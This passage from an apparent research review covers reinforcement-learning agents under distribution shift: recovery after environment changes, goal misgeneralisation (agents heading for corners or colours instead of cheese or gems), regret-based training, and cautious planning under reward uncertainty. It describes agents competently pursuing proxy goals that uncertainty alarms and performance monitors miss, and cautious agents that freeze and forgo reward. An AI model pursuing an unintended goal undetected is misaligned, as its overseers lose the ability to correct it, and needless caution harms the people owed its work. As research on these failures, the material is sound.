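| Method | Recovery from the key swap | Deadly-lava maze, from scratch | Deadly-lava maze, after training with safe lava | Runs that recovered from deadly lava |
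|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 1.50 | 1.70 | 2.56 | 60% |
| NoisyNets | 0.97 | 1.31 | 0.96 | 80% |
| RE3 | 1.21 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 20% |
| RND | 1.23 | 0.98 | 4.64 | 30% |
| ICM | 1.57 | 1.80 | 7.58 | 30% |

Plain PPO, RND and ICM agents did worse after training with safe lava than with no prior training. They had learned a route across the lava and had to unlearn it before they could find another. Starting with a fresh network might have been quicker, though results varied widely between runs.

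Balloch concludes that randomness and explicit variety in exploration help adaptation most. Results for NoisyNets support this in both tests, and results for RE3 support it in the key swap. With deadly lava, RE3's recovery time was excellent, but it counts only the 20% of runs that recovered. RE3's transfer area under the curve, which also counts the runs that failed to recover, was 0.682, compared with 0.743 for plain PPO and 0.837 for NoisyNets.

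One of Balloch's tests introduces a new object type by training agents on a board with ordinary walls, then replacing the walls with deadly lava. Nearly every run recovered, in about 410,000 steps on average for RE3, 650,000 for plain PPO and 770,000 for ICM. Plain PPO had needed about 540,000 steps to learn the original board, so it gained little or nothing from what it already knew. The results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of up to 91% of the mean. Since the lava blocks the same cells as the walls did, a safe route around the walls also avoids the lava, and the agents mainly have to stop bumping into the barrier. An unfamiliar object in the middle of the agent's usual route could be a harder test.

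The number of steps also doesn't measure how much computation an agent uses. After the key swap, DreamerV2 needed fewer steps than WorldCloner but made 382 million policy updates, compared with WorldCloner's 1.63 million. Using more computation to save steps makes sense where real steps are expensive or dangerous, but not on a small onboard computer.

### Useful changes after exploration has faded

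Researchers commonly reduce an agent's random exploration as training progresses, because random moves lower the score of a good policy. This makes the agent even less likely to discover useful changes that occur off its usual route, such as lava that becomes safe or a tile on the detour that now gives a reward of 5.

Suppose the agent makes a random move with probability ε, choosing among four directions, and the improved tile is three specific moves away from its route. From a given cell, the chance of making all three moves at random is (ε/4)³. That is 1 in 64,000 when ε is 0.1 and 1 in 64 million when ε is 0.01. If ε has fallen to zero, the agent never reaches the tile.

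Exploration bonuses don't necessarily help an agent detect a changed reward. A bonus for unfamiliar observations shrinks as the agent gets used to the board, and it doesn't rise again when the reward for touching lava changes but the lava looks the same.

In Balloch's test with lava that becomes safe, the methods kept exploring at their usual rate after the change, but NoisyNets, ICM and two other bonus methods, NGU and GIRL, did not reliably find the shortcut. DIAYN, which trains the agent to follow a varied set of behaviours, did better. Balloch expects that most or even all of the methods might have ignored the shortcut if exploration had faded in the usual way.

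The standard measure of recovery doesn't detect these failures. In a later version of the lava test, the old route earned about 0.972 and the shortcut 0.991. An agent counts as recovered once it earns 95% of 0.991, or 0.941, so one that never leaves the old route already meets this threshold. This probably explains why plain PPO and five other methods all had the same recovery time of 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. NGU and GIRL also counted as recovered in every run, although they often missed the shortcut.

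Keeping exploration high also raises the risk of fatal moves. If the usual route passes through five cells that each have deadly lava on one side, an agent that makes a random move 10% of the time steps into the lava in about 12% of episodes.

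## Which goal does an agent pursue when its training cues separate?

An agent can also go wrong when the rules and rewards are the same as in training. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes whose walls change every episode, but the cheese is always in the top right corner. The mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. A reward of 1 for reaching the corner instead would give the same total for every path through every training maze, so it would produce the same value estimates and learning updates, however many of these mazes the mouse trained on. If the researcher then moves the cheese to the middle, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner require different moves, and the training rewards don't determine which the mouse will make.

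"Reach the corner" is a proxy goal because it earns the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent competently pursues such a goal after the shift. The cheese still gives a reward of 1, so the reward has not shifted. The researcher also specified the reward correctly, unlike in Lavaland, a simulated terrain whose reward function leaves out lava.

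Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a loss of skill. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one task in *Goal Misgeneralization*. An agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learns to do so by following an expert partner. When they flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they replace the expert with a partner that always takes a wrong order, the agent follows the new partner just as closely, despite the negative rewards. Ideally, it would follow the new partner at first and stop after the first penalty.

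Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this distinction into a formal test. They compare two explanations of the agent's path. Either the path comes from an agent that pursues some reward function R, or it comes from a "device" d, a fixed rule for choosing actions that need not aim at anything:

p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | R) · prior(R)

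p_device(path) = Σ p(path | d) · prior(d)

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward on the new boards and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. Suppose the mouse walks eight cells straight to the empty corner. If all fixed rules for choosing among four moves are equally likely beforehand, p_device is (1/4)⁸, or about 0.000015. If "reach the corner" has a prior probability of 1% and a corner-seeking agent would take that path one time in ten, p_agent is at least 0.001, about 65 times as large. A mouse that bumped into a wall for the whole episode would not count as a case of goal misgeneralisation.

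The failure occurs only if training is varied enough to teach a skill that carries over to new boards. Leike and colleagues trained their lava agents on a single layout, and many of the agents ran into walls or lava when the layout changed.

### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments in Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels. The agents learned from screen pixels using PPO. In the maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the test moved this familiar object elsewhere, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training helped only partly, and agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

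In CoinRun, a side-scrolling game, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure. Shah and colleagues replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in only the last 20% of the level learned to collect them throughout the level.

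The other maze test adds objects the agent has never seen. In the first version, from 2021, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, though no exact rate was reported. In the 2022 version, the agent trained on a yellow diagonal line and then chose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to get there. Accounting only for sampling error, that agent's true rate is roughly 83% to 95%.

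Both agents followed colour. Choosing the star was a mistake if the designer wanted them to collect gems, but correct if the goal was to collect yellow things. The training reward was correct for either goal.

In the keys-and-chests test, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, so every key can open a chest, and an agent that collects every key it can find does well. The test mazes contain twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys are useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

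That detour may reduce the agent's return only slightly, since with a discount factor of 0.999, a delay of 30 steps lowers the value of a chest by about 3%. But in the 2021 version, the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen and left chests unopened.

### Why the agent followed colour

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents and found a more specific cause for the 89% result than colour being easier to learn than shape. They first noticed that, in the original test, shrinking the picture to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent may therefore have chosen the gem in some trials because it could not see the line.

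The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects that stayed visible. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Most of these agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still moved around competently.

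In the next test, a green line replaced the red one, and many agents now preferred the line to the yellow gem. This is because of how computers store colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid detects only the gem, while one that relies on the green grid detects both objects and may choose the line because its shape is familiar from training. Either grid is enough to earn full reward in training, and which one an agent comes to rely on is arbitrary.

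Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this idea on plain black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's choice in this test explained a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56), so the colour grid accounts for much of that variation but not all of it. Of another 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A test of a single trained agent could easily miss such a case, or happen to pick it.

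### Shape, colour and the order of training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) systematically varied the goal's shape and colour. Their agents learned with PPO in 8-by-8 mazes, where each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, while others went on to train on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

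Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested every pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The set included two shapes that had never appeared in training, a circle and a hollow diamond, so this is one of the few studies that measure how agents treat new object types.

The agents' choices between objects were largely consistent, although nothing in training had required this. Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's choices to give every object an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. However, agents ignored most objects, and those trained on a wider range of features pursued more objects.

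Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result in the yellow-line experiments. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Colour sometimes mattered more, though. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while one trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. Brown and Young link the usual preference for shape to a known tendency of convolutional networks to classify by shape. Since the earlier experiments also used a convolutional network, the difference in results probably also depends on the particular colours, shapes and network design.

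Agents were drawn to new shapes depending on which familiar shapes they resembled. Brown and Young fitted a model to the agents' choices, in which training on a diamond raised the value of a circle and training on a cross lowered it. An agent may therefore treat an unfamiliar object as a weaker version of its goal and approach it.

#### What a second goal leaves behind

Preferences from the first stage of training lasted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red object of another shape and then on the red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

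In the model's explanation, each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a target. If these values all rise equally fast and the target is 1, they end up as follows.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
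| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond has already given red a value of 0.5. The red cross therefore starts at half the target value, and red and cross split the remaining 0.5 equally. The agent ends up preferring diamonds to crosses, even though it was most recently rewarded for a cross. If the training order is reversed, it prefers crosses. The order makes no difference when the two goals share no features, as in the last row, and Brown and Young saw no strong order effects in that case.

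A distractor can separate cues during training. Suppose the goal is a red cross, the distractor is a red ring, and the agent is equally likely to reach the goal, the distractor or neither. In the model, the next update raises the value of "cross" by two units and "red" by one, and lowers "ring" by one. The distractor makes colour a less reliable predictor of reward, so the agent learns more from shape.

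In the full model, features can be learned at different speeds and influence one another. Fitted to all 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% for a version without the order of training and 77.3% for one using only the last goal. So an agent's earlier goals matter a good deal, but their order adds little on average. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, which is a weakness because seeds mattered so much in the yellow-line experiments. The large number of related agents makes the general patterns more believable than any single agent's preferences.

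### Choosing training levels by regret

If a few revealing levels can teach the right goal, a training method could look for them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with regret, the return an agent misses by not acting optimally. For a policy π on a level θ (one version of the board):

regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − return of π on θ

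In the example grid from the first section, the short route returns 6 and the detour returns 2, so an agent that takes the detour has a regret of 4.

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose the cheese lies away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and reaching it earns a return of 1 in every maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, against 1 for a mouse that goes to the cheese. No real training run finds the perfect policy, and one that stops within 0.02 of the optimum could produce either mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal (here, the corner) can count as nearly optimal if the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the remaining training error. Their proof does not establish how often this happens.

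Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary, a program that selects the levels where the current policy has the highest regret. The policy then learns to make that highest regret as small as possible. For the corner-seeking mouse, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1, so its policy would no longer be nearly optimal on the training levels. As the mouse learned to go to the cheese, its regret on those mazes would fall and the adversary would select others.

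Selecting levels with low return would work less well than selecting levels with high regret. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, so an adversary that selects for low return could waste training on such mazes. The regret on these mazes is 0 because no policy could do better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best possible average return on any mix of levels in the set. The guarantee requires correct rewards on the revealing levels and an adversary that finds the levels with the highest regret. A weaker adversary loosens the bound. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen, so if none of them contains a yellow star, it does not apply to how the agent behaves when it meets one.

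#### Results by share of revealing levels

The experiments used three tasks on 15-by-15 boards: one with cheese that usually lies in a corner, one with cheese that usually lies on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. In the keys-and-chests task, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of revealing levels in the underlying mix from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%.

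The study compared ordinary training on random levels with two adversaries. PLR (prioritised level replay) stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them again. ACCEL also makes small edits to stored levels, such as moving walls, and keeps the edited levels if their regret is high. To calculate regret, each adversary needs an estimate of the best possible return on a level. The "oracle" version computes this return exactly with a path-finding program, which is practical only on simple boards. The "best so far" version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level.

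| Task | Training on random levels | Training on high-regret levels |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Pursues the proxy until about 10% of levels are revealing | All versions learn the right goal at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Learns the right goal from about 1% | Learns it at some shares where random levels fail |
| Keys and chests | Pursues the proxy until about 10% | ACCEL with the oracle does well at every share above zero; ACCEL with "best so far" does worse than random levels |

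When the training levels were random and few of them distinguished the proxy goal from the intended one, the agents learned the proxy goal. They scored well on ordinary levels and kept their skills in the test levels, where they scored highly on the proxy goal.

The most capable combination, ACCEL with the oracle, was robust on all three tasks even when only one level in 100,000 was revealing. PLR with the "best so far" estimate was the least robust overall. When the share of revealing levels was 0%, these methods had no revealing levels to select, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never drawn and the standard edits never turned an ordinary level into a revealing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could learn the right goal even from 0%.

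The keys-and-chests failure comes from a bad estimate of regret. Suppose the best policy opens three chests on some level, but the agent has never opened more than one there and still opens one. The true regret is 2, but the estimate uses the agent's best result so far, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the adversary discards a level the agent needs. On ordinary levels, chests are plentiful and lucky runs are common, so the estimate is often higher. ACCEL's editing made the failure worse, apparently because it produced more of the levels with high estimated regret.

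### Confident pursuit of the wrong goal

An uncertainty alarm might be expected to go off when two cues separate for the first time. Whether it does depends on how the networks resolved the ambiguity in training. Take a linear value model like the one used earlier for the input that was always zero, this time with an input for the corner and one for the cheese. Suppose position is easier to learn, so that the corner input is three times as strong:

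Q = 3w₁·corner + w₂·cheese

In training, both inputs are always 1 on a successful route, and the reward is 10. Any weights with 3w₁ + w₂ = 10 fit the data perfectly. Each update changes w₁ three times as fast as w₂, so weights that start near zero end near w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. With these weights, the corner contributes 9 to the estimate and the cheese contributes 1.

After the researcher moves the cheese, ten networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.1 all value the route to the empty corner at about 9 and the route to the cheese at about 1. Each estimate has a variance of only about 0.009 across the networks. Adding the ordinary variance of 0.02 from the earlier example gives 0.029, which is still below that example's alarm threshold of 0.035. The networks agree because they share the same bias, so their agreement is not evidence that they learned the right goal.

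Random priors with weights of standard deviation 0.5 would raise the variance to about 0.23 and set off the alarm. However, all ten networks would almost certainly still value the corner far above the cheese, and the alarm would be no evidence of which goal the designer intended.

The yellow-line experiments suggest that an ensemble of ten of those agents would mostly agree on the yellow gem over the red line, but might well split between the gem and a green line. None of these studies tested an uncertainty alarm on its misgeneralising agents, so it is unknown how often one would go off. Researchers have since tested CoinRun agents that can ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

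In some agents, the part that estimates value (the critic) may have learned a different goal from the part that acts (the actor). Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun, where the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value a location. When the goals differ like this, the critic's uncertainty is a poor guide to what the actor will do.

A world model would be of little use once the mouse is walking, because every step has its usual effect. Only the missing reward at the corner contradicts what the mouse learned, so a reward detector could respond only after the mouse had reached the wrong place. Such late detection matters little when the mouse is looking for cheese, but it could matter a lot if an agent's action were irreversible.

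Ordinary performance monitoring can also miss the failure. In the simplified yellow-line mazes, trained agents took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, and random agents took 96. An agent heading for the wrong object can be just as quick as one heading for the right one, so episode length doesn't reveal the failure. To detect the ambiguity before the agent acts, a monitor would have to keep several goals that fit the training rewards and check whether pursuing them would require different moves on the new board.

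## Can uncertainty about reward make an agent cautious near unknown objects?

An agent that keeps several candidate reward functions can look for a plan that is acceptable under most of them, or even under the worst of them. Disagreement between the candidates then affects the agent's choice directly, whereas an alarm only has an effect if someone or something responds to it.

### Planning for the worst models

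In the illustrative grid from the first section, the short route returns 6 if the strange tile on it is harmless, and the detour returns 2. Suppose the agent has ten reward models. Eight give the tile a reward of 0 and two give it −10, so the short route returns 6 under eight models and −4 under two. Its average return is (8 × 6 − 2 × 4)/10 = 4, which is higher than the detour's 2, so an agent that maximises the average return crosses the tile.

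A more cautious planner values each route by averaging only the k lowest of the ten models' estimates. All ten estimates for the detour are 2, so only the short route's value depends on k.

| k | Short route, averaged over the k worst models | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −4 | Detour |
| 3 | −0.67 | Detour |
| 4 | 1 | Detour |
| 5 | 2 | Either |
| 6 | 2.67 | Short route |
| 10 | 4 | Short route |

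In effect, the planner treats the probability of harm as 2/k instead of 2/10 (and as 1 when k is 1 or 2).

A small k changes the agent's decision only if the two models give the tile a penalty between 4 and 20. If they gave it −3, crossing would return 3 even under those models, and the agent would take the short route whatever the value of k. If they gave it −30, the short route would average 0, and even an agent that maximises the average would avoid the tile.

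If all ten models predict a reward of 0 for the tile, the short route is worth 6 for every k, so making the planner more cautious can't make up for the lack of disagreement. The models in an ensemble can share this blind spot, for instance when weight decay has shrunk their weights on an input that was always zero during training.

Having a few models that penalise the tile may not be enough to make the agent avoid it either. Practical versions repeatedly draw a fresh sample of N models. If only 1% of all models penalise the tile, a sample of 20 includes at least one of them about 18% of the time. The short route is then worth about 6 − 10 × 0.18 = 4.2 on average, even with k = 1, so the agent still crosses the tile. It switches to the detour once about 2.5% of all models penalise the tile.

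### The stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) infer the candidate reward functions from the reward function that a designer wrote down. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The stated reward is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in that environment, but it may not be evidence about what the designer wants on terrain that the environment lacks.

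They give each kind of terrain a weight, and a route's reward is the sum of the weights of its cells. Write w for the true weights, and φ for the amount of each terrain that an agent would cross in training if it followed the stated reward. The probability that a designer with true weights w would write down that reward is

P(stated reward | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ)

The product w · φ is the true value of the resulting behaviour to the designer, and β measures how well the designer chooses rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, a probability distribution over the true weights given the stated reward.

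Suppose the designer forgets lava, so that its stated weight is 0. The training map contains no lava, so φ is zero for lava and its true weight drops out of the formula. A true weight of −10 explains the designer's choice as well as a weight of 0 does, so the agent's posterior for lava is the same as its prior. The weight on grass stays in the formula because it affects which route the agent takes in training. The lava feature is the same always-zero input that ensembles handle badly, but here no amount of training removes the uncertainty.

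The exact posterior takes a lot of computation because it requires comparing the stated reward with every other reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it in two ways. One compares the stated reward with only a sample of the alternatives. The other treats the behaviour that the stated reward produces as expert demonstrations and infers the reward from those.

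Uncertainty about reward doesn't make an agent cautious if it plans for the average over the posterior, because that is the same as planning with a single average reward function. Instead, the agent draws several sets of reward weights from the posterior and looks for the route with the best worst case across them. It can take the worst case once for the whole route or separately for each cell. Suppose the short route earns 6 before penalties and crosses two unfamiliar cells. One set of weights gives only the first cell −10, and another gives only the second −10. The worst case for the whole route is 6 − 10 = −4. Taken cell by cell, it is 6 − 20 = −14, although no set of weights penalises both cells. The cell-by-cell version worked substantially better in tests, probably because no single set of weights has to be pessimistic about every terrain at once.

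Worst-case planning also needs a reference point against which to measure every route. Changing the reference doesn't change which route has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. A very uncertain agent tries to stay where it is if the reference is its starting position, or to repeat its typical training behaviour if that is the reference. Using training behaviour worked best here because the test maps usually still offered a route much like those in training. In driving, neither stopping nor carrying on as usual is always safe, so the designer's choice of reference partly determines what the agent treats as cautious.

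### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a gridworld with dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, an object type the agent had not encountered in training. They recorded the share of runs in which the agent entered at least one lava cell.

In the easiest condition, the agent's input had a feature for lava that was always zero in training. Agents that took the stated reward literally had no reason to go around the lava, while agents that used the posterior and planned for the worst case largely avoided it.

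Another condition gave the agent two sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test maps, one sensor registered lava as a target and the other registered it as grass. The cautious agent headed for targets that both sensors registered as targets. The mouse's maze has a similar ambiguity between the corner and the cheese, but a cautious planner can resolve it only if some cell matches both cues.

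In the harder conditions, no single feature identifies lava. Each cell instead produces 50 numbers, drawn from a distribution that depends on its terrain. In one version, the designer fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The examples include no lava, so the fitted reward for lava is arbitrary. But many combinations of the 50 weights are consistent with behaviour on the other three terrains, and some of them penalise lava. The cautious agent again avoided lava.

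In the other version, a classifier first labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on the label. All methods did much worse. At least one lava cell was fairly likely to look like a target, and the inference worked only with terrain that the classifier had already labelled. Caution about reward therefore depends on the inputs the reward model receives.

This score counts only touching lava as a failure, so an agent that never left its starting cell would get a perfect result. Lavaland is therefore good evidence that the method produces avoidance, but poor evidence about how much that avoidance hinders the agent's task. The rewards were also linear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the input were the colour of each terrain, probably no linear reward would represent what the designer wants, and the posterior would then be spread over wrong reward functions.

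### Two thousand reward networks

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, do without the designer's formula. They train 2,000 neural networks to predict reward from experience, each with its own starting weights and its own ordering of the data. (The results here are those of the 2021 version; a journal published the paper in 2025.)

The planner, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimisation, adapts a method from game theory. In each round, it draws N networks that it has not used before, evaluates the current policy under each, and averages the k networks under which it scores lowest. In every state, it then shifts the policy towards the actions that would have done better under that average. With N = 20, a hundred rounds use up all 2,000 networks.

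Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that the policy approaches the best possible one for the chosen k and N, but the proof is of little use at the scale of their experiments. For a task with five actions and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the remaining error after 100 rounds is more than 40 times the largest possible reward, on a scale where two policies can differ by at most twice that reward. The practical evidence for the method is that its results levelled off quickly and varied little between runs.

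#### Clothes among the digits

The first tests used images instead of a board. The agent saw a handwritten digit and earned a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. An eleventh, safe action always earned 0.25. After training, the images showed clothing or letters, which have no correct digit. An agent guided by a single network chose the safe action for less than 2% of the clothing images.

A planner that used the most pessimistic of 20 networks chose the cautious option for 89% of the clothing images when it planned for each image separately, but for only 29% when it planned for all of them together. When it planned for them together, it used the network that was most pessimistic on average over thousands of images, and that network may be optimistic about some of them. The same thing happened in Lavaland when the agent used one worst case for a whole route.

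A cautious planner favours the safe action because the networks all predict about the same reward for it, 0.25. If those predictions had also varied, the worst case for the safe action might have looked as bad as the worst case for a guess. This happened when Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits. The table shows, for each amount of data, how cautious the agent was on unfamiliar images and how many familiar digits it still labelled correctly when it planned for each image separately.

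| Share of training data | Did a smaller k produce caution on unfamiliar images? | Digits correct, average of 10 networks | Digits correct, worst of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No | 96.1% | 87.0% |
| 10% | Yes, most strongly | 98.7% | 88.8% |
| 100% | Yes | 99.4% | 96.6% |

With 1% of the data, the cautious planner lost nine percentage points on familiar digits and gained nothing on unfamiliar images. In the illustrative grid, an agent with so little data would have models that also give different values for the detour. If one of them put the detour at −5, a worst-case planner would cross the tile, whose worst case is −4.

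#### Obstacles on the road

The last test is a gridworld in which a car drives along a two-lane road with a ditch on either side. The driver sees two cells ahead but can travel three cells per step. The driver gains 1 point for each cell of progress, loses 2 for each ditch cell, and loses twice the car's speed for hitting an obstacle. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches. After training, they can also appear on the road, so the driver meets a familiar object in a new place.

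Planners that averaged all the networks almost always drove at full speed. With a smaller k, the car drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, at lower speeds. The networks had learned from the ditch that collisions reduce reward, but only some of them generalized this to the road. A small k gives those networks more influence. With an unknown kind of obstacle, the networks would have no such experience to generalize from, so this result can't replace a test with a new object type.

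The planner also knew exactly how the new grid worked, including that obstacles would now appear on the road. Only the rewards were uncertain, so this kind of caution doesn't help when an object's effect changes, as with the swapped key. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call known dynamics a strong assumption. If the dynamics were unknown, a sound planner might have to consider everything that has happened so far and not just the current state, which quickly becomes impractical.

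Training the networks took most of the computation, about 833 hours of processor time for a very small grid. A run of the planner took about three minutes, but the planner stored a separate entry for every state, and larger tasks have too many states for that.

### Rewards the agent never sees

In many real tasks, an agent gets no feedback on some of its actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) study this case in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*. In a monitored decision process, every action earns its usual reward, but a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees that reward. Unseen rewards still count towards the agent's true score.

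The agent waters plants on a 10-by-10 board. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one or 0.2 for watering the floor. A reward model learns from the rewards the agent sees, and the agent, a DQN, learns from the model's predictions across the whole board. When the agent saw rewards only in the left half, it watered plants properly in both halves. An agent that counted unseen rewards as zero neglected the right half.

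The extrapolation went wrong when the right half also contained cacti, which make the agent lose 1 point each time it waters them. The agent watered them about as often as the plants, perhaps because of how the objects are encoded. A plant has the code 110, a cactus 011 and the floor 000. To predict −0.2 for the floor and 1 for a dry plant, a simple linear model must add 1.2 for the plant's code. In training, the first two digits always appear together, so the model would naturally give each a weight of 0.6. The third digit is always zero in training and has no learned weight. The model then predicts −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4 for watering a cactus, so the agent waters it.

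Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation, and measure it by dividing the model's squared error on unseen rewards by its squared error on seen ones. The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and about two billion with them. The second figure is so large mostly because the error on seen rewards had become very small. For example, if the error on cacti stays at 0.3 while the error on seen rewards falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the ratio rises from 300 to 300,000 even though the agent's behaviour does not change.

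#### Five unfamiliar plants

In the final test, the left half contains plants and cacti, so the agent can learn about both. The right half adds plants with one of the five codes that the agent has never received a reward for. These object types are new to the reward model, though every digit in their codes was used during training.

The linear model again roughly predicts the agent's behavior. The smallest weights that fit the floor, plants and cacti are about 1.07, 0.13 and −0.93 for the three digits. They predict a reward of 0.87 for watering a plant with the code 100, 0.07 for the code 111, and negative rewards for the other three. The agent, which used a single neural network as its reward model, watered 100 heavily, 111 occasionally, and the rest hardly ever.

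For the cautious versions, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models and gave the agent the average of the k lowest of ten predictions. The table shows the average number of waterings per episode over 30 runs.

| Plant | One model | Average of 10 | Worst 5 of 10 | Worst 1 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rewards seen | 3.28 | 4.78 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Ordinary, rewards unseen | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
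| Unfamiliar, code 100 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Unfamiliar, code 111 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The most cautious agent watered plant 100 about 80% less than the single-model agent did, and watered ordinary plants more. Averaging ten models, without planning for the worst case, accounted for 85% of that reduction, cutting the waterings of plant 100 from 4.01 to 1.23. The single-model figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02, so the agent probably watered this plant constantly in some runs and barely at all in others.

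Caution had a smaller, selective effect of its own. Using the worst of ten models instead of their average cut waterings of 100 by 39% and waterings of ordinary plants by about 12%. The 12% cut is a drawback because those plants needed the water.

### Does such an agent avoid everything new?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent planning for the worst case may avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Whether it does depends on the planning rule. Suppose that eight of the ten models give the strange tile 0 and the other two give it +10. Crossing then returns at least 6 under every model, so a worst-case planner crosses. Some planners instead subtract the variance of the predicted returns from their average. Here the average is 8 and the variance is 16, so crossing scores −8 and the agent takes the detour, even though no model assigns the tile a lower reward than bare floor.

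Worst-case planning avoids the gold only when at least one model predicts harm. For an unknown object, at least one usually should, because a posterior based on no evidence about the tile is likely to include rewards of both +10 and −10. Worst-case planning then uses the −10.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious on a 12-by-12 gridworld. The agent inferred the true reward from answers to questions about candidate reward functions. A program that knew the true reward gave the answers in place of a human. While the agent was still unsure, its cautious routes were more predictable but earned much less, and some settings kept it close to its starting position. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and adds that a large enough penalty on variance could make an agent prefer an action it knows to be harmful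 to a good one it is unsure of. The loss nearly vanished once the answers had settled the reward function. In one experiment, each new batch of boards introduced features that had been zero until then. The agent still reached near-optimal performance after about 40 belief updates, compared with at most 30 when every feature was present from the start. These results come from a single preprint, and the program's answers were more reliable than a person's would be.

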